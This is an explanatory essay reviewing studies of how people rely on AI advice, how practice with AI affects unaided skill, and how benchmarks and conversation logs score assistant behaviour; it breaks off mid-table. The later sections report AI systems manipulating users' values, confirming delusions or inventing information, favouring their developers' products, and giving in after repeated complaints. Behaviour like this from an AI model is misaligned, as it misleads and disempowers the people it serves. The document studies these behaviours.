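*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the best-known experiments that hide errors in AI answers. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to deliberately handing over part of a task, as with a calculator. Across three experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials.

The questions came from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. Participants could open a ChatGPT window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

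In the first experiment, people without AI answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. People with AI answered 71.0 percent correctly when the AI was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. Having AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

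The 79.8 percent figure overstates the harm the AI did, because many people make the same mistakes unaided, and Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer that would show who had. The fall in accuracy gives a better estimate. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the trials with a wrong AI, but people opened the chat in only 52.8 percent of them. If an unopened chat has no effect, the whole fall came from the trials where people opened it, and accuracy in those trials fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So the wrong AI led someone to miss a question they would have answered correctly in about one in four consultations, rather than four in five.

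Pooling all three experiments, Shaw and Nave write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the AI was right than when it was wrong. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the percentages. In the first experiment, participants answered correctly 71.0 percent of the time when the AI was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.3.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0 to 71.3 percent when the AI was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less selective about which advice they followed.

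In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No incentives | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
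| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persisted, and the accuracy gap barely changed, falling from 38 points to 36. But the following gap grew from 8 points to 35. People offered money and given feedback became much better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the feedback also gave people a chance to discover that the AI made mistakes.

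"Surrender" also describes a mental process, while Shaw and Nave recorded which answers people gave. Their data don't distinguish a participant who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing from one who copied the answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it, which studies tend to merge. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured suspicion or checking. Researchers need to record checking itself, for example by logging whether people open a cited source or ask a follow-up question, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend.

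### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Declining to answer a hard question is sometimes the best response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined, which Shaw and Nave did not. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The table shows how often they declined.

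| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: pre-recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

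People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Without money at stake, they answered correctly 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people without AI. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without AI.

Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for "I don't know". They asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers than people who had AI but no money at stake. Still, in the third experiment, only 16 percent of their responses were correct and 8 percent were "I don't know", which works out to an average loss of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

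The main limitation, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, is that they picked details people rarely describe online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. The researchers also tried three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models had reason to expect a good answer. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. A person who believes the AI is right 90 percent of the time expects to gain 8 cents by repeating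 its answer. When no money is at stake, there is no penalty for a wrong guess.

The experiments show that people failed to notice when questions were beyond the AI's ability, and that they used its answers in some cases where they would otherwise have answered correctly or admitted they didn't know. These results don't show that people with a reliable AI would be wrong to answer more often.

### When following the AI is the better policy

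Suppose an AI system is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and a user is right on 60 percent. To beat the 90 percent she would get by always following the AI, she has to overrule it mostly when it is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that she catches, and $f$ the share of its right answers that she overrules by mistake. Then

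$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $(1-p)c$ is greater than $pf$. With $p = 0.9$, she has to catch wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she overrules right ones. With an AI that is right half the time, she only has to catch wrong answers more often than she overrules right ones.

| User's policy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers overruled | Score if AI is 90% accurate | Score if AI is 50% accurate |
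|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Ignores the AI | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Overrules often | 50% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| Overrules selectively | 50% | 2% | 93% | 74% |

With the AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the user who often overrules it would do better by always following it, even though she catches half of its mistakes, which sounds like good critical thinking. The AI gives her nine right answers for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to reject a right answer than to catch a mistake.

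Shaw and Nave's participants fall short of this threshold. In the first experiment, they overruled 20.2 percent of wrong answers and 7.3 percent of right ones, a ratio of just under 3. If they overruled at the same rates on yes-or-no questions with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score about 85 percent, less than if they had accepted every answer. Even the group given money and feedback (42.3 and 7.8 percent) would score only about 87 percent. These figures are rough, since people might overrule a more accurate AI less often. But they show that an experiment with an AI that is wrong half the time can make accepting its answers look foolish, even if doing so would be sensible with a more accurate AI.

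Checking can improve on all of these policies, but it takes time. Say a man asks an AI which cartridge fits his printer. The AI has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80 percent of its errors, and a wrong cartridge would cost him £5. Checking saves him 40p on average (0.1 × 0.8 × £5). If the check takes five minutes and he values that time at £1, he is better off skipping it. If the question is about his tax return and a mistake would cost £500, the same check saves him £40 on average. If he had reason to think the AI was wrong half the time, checking the cartridge would save him £2 on average, so he should check that too.

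An unchecked answer is therefore weak evidence of lost independence unless the researcher also knows how accurate the user could reasonably expect the AI to be, how accurate the user is alone, how much time and effort checking takes and how often it works, and how much harm a mistake would do. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe reliance as depending on how accurate people *think* they and the AI are, and on what is at stake. These beliefs can be wrong. Following a bad AI is a reasonable mistake for a user who has always seen it be right, but a more serious problem for one who has repeatedly seen it fail.

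*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. The comparison separates losses caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and the ideal user would overrule 5 percent of its answers, all of them wrong, and score 95 percent. Someone who never overrules the AI scores 90 percent, losing 5 points by relying on it too much. Someone who overrules 5 percent of its answers at random scores 86 percent. This person relies on the AI as often as the ideal user does, so the whole 9-point loss comes from failing to tell which answers are wrong.

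On Carter and Levy's view, reliance that stays the same when the reasons for it change would be better evidence. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, many people adjusted their reliance when they had money at stake and feedback on their answers, although they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues interpret their own results with money at stake similarly, writing that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". Their experiments were too short to show whether months of use change that capacity.

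### Making people stop and think

Designers can also try to make people check more. **Cognitive forcing** means interrupting people before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first or asking why the AI might be wrong. To judge whether it works, researchers have to find out whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong or just followed all advice less. These invented figures show the difference:

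| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Following gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Prompt A | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Prompt B | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

Prompt A made people more suspicious of all advice, while prompt B helped them spot mistakes. The two prompts would look equally good in an experiment that tested only wrong advice.

Much of the published evidence concerns over-reliance alone. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But users tend to dislike it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies forcing made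 people more inclined to accept a machine's suggestions, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment is more informative because they scored over-reliance and under-reliance separately. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

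According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who got it accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but after correction for multiple comparisons they differed significantly only from people who got the what-if prompt. None of the prompts significantly changed over-reliance or under-reliance compared with no prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. With only 45 to 60 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no good evidence that the prompts helped people tell good drafts from flawed ones.

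Making AI answers easier to check looks more promising. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when an AI cites sources, which make checking easier, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings had the weakest effects. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular AI system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task.

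*Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer. But people are poor judges of which prompts work. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, although those who used the what-if prompt accepted the largest number of flawed drafts.

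## Measuring what people can do without the AI

Researchers have to take the AI away to measure what people can do without it. An experiment in which people keep using the AI can show whether they catch its mistakes, but not what they could have done alone. Researchers also have to establish that a skill has been lost before they can judge whether the loss matters, which depends on what the person needs the skill for.

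### The withdrawal design

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers first test everyone without AI, then randomly assign people to practise with or without it. Afterwards they remove the AI and give both groups the same new problems to solve alone. They compare how many problems each group solves and, if people can skip problems, how often each group gives up.

Here is an invented example:

| | First test, no AI | Practice | Final test, no AI |
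|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Control group | 50% | 60% | 65% |

The AI group's final score was 5 points above its starting score, 35 points below its practice score and 10 points below the control group's final score. The 10-point gap is the effect of practising with AI, because the control group shows what people would have learned without it. The 35-point fall mostly shows that the AI was good at the problems.

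Data from AI companies usually contain only the equivalent of the 90 percent, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

### The persistence study

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

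The second experiment added a test at the start. The third used a reading comprehension task, in which people read two short texts on a topic and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. The table shows the results after people lost access to the AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI / control | Skipped: AI / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
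| 2: fractions, with a first test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the skip rates in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. So the analysis left out 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, which removed more of the weakest people from the control group. In the second experiment, they selected people by their scores from before the AI was available, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6 points (0.20 standard deviations).

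The reading gap of 13 points (0.42 standard deviations) has a wide confidence interval, from 0.11 to 0.73 standard deviations. Part of the gap reflects the AI group's higher rate of skipping, since skipped problems count as unsolved. If the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, the gap would have shrunk by about 7 points, and the remaining 6 or so came from wrong answers.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. People who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted quick answers may have been less patient to begin with. The groups scored similarly on the first test, but it had only three easy problems.

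Everyone took the final test within minutes of losing the AI, after a session of about 15 minutes. The experiments therefore don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it grows with months of use.

### Two tutors in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested a longer period of use with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor ran on the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers.

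During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. The abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that after the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. According to Fan, the GPT Tutor group had no statistically detectable deficit, which suggests but doesn't prove that better design can prevent the harm.

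Ordinary closed-book exams can also serve as a withdrawal test. PPC Land describes a 2026 working paper by Stromberg, Lei and Wu, who tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Generative AI raised homework scores by 18 percent but lowered exam scores by 20 percent, so pupils judged only on homework would have appeared to be learning more.

### When practice with AI helps

Other withdrawal experiments have found gains. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 people a short lesson on professional writing, then had some of them practise rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool. When everyone later wrote without AI, those who had practised with it did 0.38 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone, and the advantage was just as large a day later. They had also put in less effort while practising.

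In a later experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool, so the AI may have taught by example. However, a language model scored the letters on the same five writing principles the tool followed. Human readers also preferred the AI group's letters, but by a small margin.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) supervised undergraduates in person while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Access to AI raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Fan notes that these students, like those in the persistence study, chose how to use the AI.

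Fan also describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. Those with unrestricted access scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later, so a deficit can last longer than people's annoyance at losing a tool. Practice with AI can therefore help or harm unaided performance, and developers can't assume that a result for one product applies to another.

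### Doctors who had worked with AI

Experienced professionals could lose skills that students are still learning. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. This fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

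The study had no control group, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The doctors were also still using AI in some examinations while working without it in others.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was completely removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

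| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Their rate started at 28.3 percent, so the interval is compatible with anything from a fall to about 23 percent to a rise to about 31 percent. The study could therefore have missed a loss slightly smaller than the Polish one.

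Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it. The Norwegian trial also lacked a control group, and its inexperienced doctors kept gaining experience for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss.

### What a null result can rule out

In *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to read up on a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear uniforms. They then explained their position in a few sentences. The researchers scored these explanations from 0 to 4 for critical reasoning, based on how coherent they were and which perspectives they mentioned. Search users averaged 2.85 and chatbot users 2.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

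How large an effect could the study have missed? Each average had a standard error of 0.09, which is a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.13$$

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed difference of −0.03. It runs from −0.28 to +0.22 points. One standard deviation was about 0.89 points, so the chatbot could have lowered critical reasoning by as much as 0.32 standard deviations or raised it by as much as 0.25.

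This makes a harm of half a standard deviation, the size Yu and colleagues planned their study to detect, very unlikely. But it doesn't rule out a harm of 0.20, the size of the gap in the second fractions experiment. To rule out any harm larger than 0.1, they would have needed about 770 people in each group, even with identical averages.

The comparison also can't show whether people reason worse with a chatbot than on their own, because search engines might weaken reasoning equally. Chatbot users spent longer on their research, an average of 479 seconds compared with 329, so they may have needed more time to reason equally well. Yu and colleagues cite much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants in total, in which people who learned from a language model developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search.

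### Questionnaires and correlations

Asking people how AI affects them is much easier than testing what they can do without it. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, lists several validated scales of AI dependence and offers a free self-check, which Alam acknowledges has no evidence of reliability or validity. Even a validated scale measures only how dependent people feel or say they are. It can help researchers decide whom to test, but it doesn't show that people with high scores can do less without AI.

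Self-ratings can miss real differences in performance. In an experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who had practised with AI wrote clearly better letters than the others but rated their own writing skill about the same. Self-reports can also make a harmless change look like a loss. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such answers describe people's experiences and don't demonstrate lost skill. A worker may be saving effort on tasks that don't need it.

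Some researchers combine a questionnaire with a reasoning test. Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 22 people and gave them seven short puzzles. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to +0.07, so there may be no relationship.

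A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not show what caused what. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a survey of 299 students by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which students who routinely used and trusted AI tended to reflect less. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which delegating work weakens people's abilities, and weaker abilities make them delegate more. To test this, researchers would have to measure AI use and unaided ability several times in the same people, and ideally assign some of them to use AI less.

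### The brain-recording study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, which means the signals from different electrodes were the least closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them.

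Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote alone and people who had written alone got ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed some of the differences from the earlier sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their critical comment on the paper that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for running so many. If the groups didn't differ, 1,000 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 50 statistically significant results by chance. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

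That session was a small withdrawal test, but people wrote on topics they had already written about, and no group kept its original tool for comparison. Familiarity with the topic could therefore explain some of the changes.

Even a reliable EEG difference would be hard to interpret. Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy, a shift in attention or lower motivation. People do something different when an AI writes for them, just as their leg muscles are less active in a car than on a bicycle. To find out whether they have lost any ability, researchers would still have to test their unaided writing.

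The results on ownership and quoting are more relevant to Konigsberg's idea of authorship. But participants who felt less ownership may have been right, because ChatGPT had written more of the text.

### Lost skill, lost motivation or skill never gained

When people who have used an AI do worse without it than a control group, they may have lost skill, lost motivation, or never gained the skill because the AI did their practice for them. Similarly, three students might leave the same fraction problem blank because one has forgotten how to solve it, one can't be bothered, and one never learned.

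To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a first test, a final test of equal difficulty, and a bonus for correct answers on the final test, offered to a random half of each group. These invented figures show what each explanation predicts:

| | First test | Final test, no bonus | Final test, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| AI group: lost skill | 60% | 50% | 52% |
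| AI group: lost motivation | 60% | 55% | 72% |
| AI group: skill never gained | 60% | 60% | 62% |

If the AI group has only lost motivation, the bonus closes the gap. If the gap remains, comparison with the first test shows whether the AI group got worse or just failed to improve. Real results may be mixed. For example, the bonus may close half the gap.

To make the two tests equally difficult, researchers can write two versions and randomly choose which one each person takes first. Another group that neither practises nor uses AI would show how much people forget simply from not practising. Repeating the final test a week later, with new problems, would show whether the gap was just a brief reaction to losing the AI.

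Liu and colleagues' experiments can't separate lost skill from missed practice or lost motivation. Participants got no bonus for correct answers, and the final fraction problems were harder than those on the first test, so a lower final score doesn't show that anyone got worse. One of the three final problems was also an exact copy of a practice problem, which may have helped people who had worked it out themselves. Lost skill is the least plausible of the three explanations, because people are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes.

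An experiment with logic puzzles provides clearer evidence of skill never gained. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order according to five rules, and paid them for correct solutions. In the middle phase, some people could buy hints from an AI, at either a low or a high price. All three groups improved between the first and last phases, which had no AI. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute and the group with cheap hints by 1.32, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

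On the final puzzles, the two groups were equally accurate, but people who had practiced with cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the other group. A test that measured only accuracy would have found no effect. The people who had cheap hints seem to have learned less from practice, though they hadn't become worse at the puzzles.

Lira and colleagues also rewarded good unaided work, as did *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with 1,174 people in Argentina. Participants who used AI to analyse a business problem then answered questions about it alone, and did no worse than those who had never had AI. Money may restore effort that people would otherwise withhold. But the tasks differed from Liu and colleagues' in many other ways, and nobody has randomly varied the bonus within one of these experiments.

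A test with a bonus measures what people can do, while an unpaid test is closer to measuring what they will do on an ordinary day, so an evaluator concerned about independent thinking should report both results.

When experienced doctors perform worse without AI than they used to, it is unlikely that they never learned the skill, but researchers still have to determine whether they lost it, made less effort, or saw different kinds of patients. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing an AI tool to different teams in random order. Each month, researchers could compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it, so a seasonal change would affect both. They would measure unaided performance on cases with known answers, and randomly assign some teams to extra training without AI. If that training prevented the decline, it would suggest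 that the doctors' skills had faded from lack of practice.

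## Scoring model behaviour and real conversations

All of these experiments need participants, and the ones on lasting skills can take months. Researchers can get some answers sooner by sending a model test messages and scoring its replies, or by studying conversations that people have already had with it. Both methods measure propensity, which is how often an AI system shows a given behaviour. They have no control group, so they can't show how the behaviour affects people's thinking.

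### An automated test of six behaviours

HumanAgencyBench measures how often AI assistants do six things that should support their users' agency:

- ask clarifying questions
- avoid manipulating the user's values
- correct misinformation
- leave important decisions to the user
- encourage learning
- maintain social boundaries, for example by not acting as the user's partner

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages that a user might send, based on instructions, a few handwritten examples and a random piece of context, such as a choice between two job offers. GPT-4.1 then scored how well each message tested the behaviour, and the developers kept the 2,000 highest-scoring messages. To avoid repetition, they used a program to sort these into 500 groups of similar messages and keep the most typical message from each group.

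Each assistant answers all 500 messages. Another OpenAI model, o3, judges each answer by listing which deductions from a fixed rubric apply. Suppose a user asks which of two jobs to take. Under an invented ten-point rubric, a reply might lose 5 points for choosing a job and 2 more for not asking what matters to the user, leaving 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. The assistant's score is its average over the 500 replies.

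The developers tested 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. The table shows the three with the highest overall scores, in percent:

| Behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 (Thinking) | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 66.9 | 62.2 | 81.4 | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | 14.5 | 34.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | 50.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 39.6 |
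| Leave important decisions to the user | 58.1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | 48.3 | 62.0 | 32.8 | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | 89.2 | 23.9 | 16.2 | 33.0 |
| Overall | 54.6 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 35.3 |

The three overall scores are almost the same, but the models behave very differently. A parent worried about a lonely teenager would care most about social boundaries, where the scores range from 16 to 89 percent. The overall score is useful only to someone who thinks all six behaviours matter equally.

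Using models from the same company to write, judge and take the test could favour that company. To check this, the developers had three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, rejudge 20 of the assistants. For every behaviour, these models ranked the assistants in nearly the same order as o3 did, with rank correlations of at least 0.91.

The developers also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. o3's ratings agreed more closely with the participants' average (0.58, where 1 is perfect) than a typical participant's ratings did with the average of the others (0.32). Participants may have agreed so little with each other because they rated carelessly, or because they have different ideas about what supports someone's agency. A better judge would help only with the carelessness.

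### Do the six behaviours help everyone?

Some users don't want these behaviours. In 2024, one complained online that Claude asked too many clarifying questions when told to correct code. The typical reply in the learning test explained the steps and then gave the answer, leaving the user little to work out. That is a drawback for the trainee accountant, but it would probably suit the shopkeeper who just wants her tax bill.

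Social boundaries are more controversial. Some of the highest-scoring models consistently refused to form a close relationship even when the user explained why they wanted one. Bye and Kuhlmann's objection applies here because rewarding this refusal overrides what these users say about their own lives. The benchmark's developers owe them a reason. There may be a good one, such as evidence that these relationships displace human ones, but the developers don't provide it.

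The behaviours can also conflict. Avoiding value manipulation mostly means accepting what the user cares about, while leaving decisions to the user can mean refusing a direct request to decide. This may be why Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the worst scores for avoiding value manipulation, at 25 percent on average. The test for value manipulation uses messages from users with strange values, such as a deep attachment to certain colours or numbers, to avoid political and religious disputes. An assistant that respects these values may not be as respectful of a user's religion.

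HumanAgencyBench's developers accept much of this. They don't want companies to train models to maximise the scores, and they make no claims about the settings in which an assistant should support agency more or less. One improvement would be to include the user's purpose in the message. The same tax question could come from someone who only needs the figure or from someone studying for an exam next week, and the judge could score whether the assistant responds to them differently.

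DarkBench uses a similar method to look for "dark patterns", design tricks that benefit a company at its users' expense. For example, its prompts test whether a chatbot favours its developer's products or tries to keep people chatting. These behaviours are less open to dispute, since hardly any users benefit from hidden favouritism.

### What simulated users can stand in for

A language model wrote the user messages in these tests. Every model tested gets exactly the same messages, which makes the tests useful for comparing models. A developer can also run them before releasing a model, and can simulate a suicidal or delusional user without putting a real person at risk.

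But simulated users can't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers choose the messages. In one part of their study, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could disempower the user. They then kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. If an assistant failed on half of these, that would reveal very little about how often it fails with the public.

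A simulated user also has no beliefs to change or skills to lose. If it writes "You've convinced me", that is only a prediction of what a person might write. Unrealistic replies can also change how the assistant behaves in a long conversation. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated users as with real people. Comparing the two groups on the same task, as this study did, is a good way to find out how far to trust a simulation.

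HumanAgencyBench avoids this problem by scoring only one reply to one message. It therefore misses behaviour that develops over a longer exchange, such as an assistant that disagrees at first and gives in after the fifth complaint.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Records of real conversations can show how often something happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values, so the researchers looked for the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment.

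To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only the results. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code. It also removed conversations with users who had malicious aims, since the researchers didn't think an assistant should empower them. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 percent of the original set.

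A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of the scales measured disempowerment potential:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | AI lets a minor error pass | AI supports questionable beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | User sometimes asks for the AI's view | User regularly has the AI decide what is right or wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgment |
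| Action distortion | User asks about small decisions | User regularly hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

When the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that it had happened. Finally, Claude described each conversation's relevant features, a program grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups.

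Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about 1,140 in the sample. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
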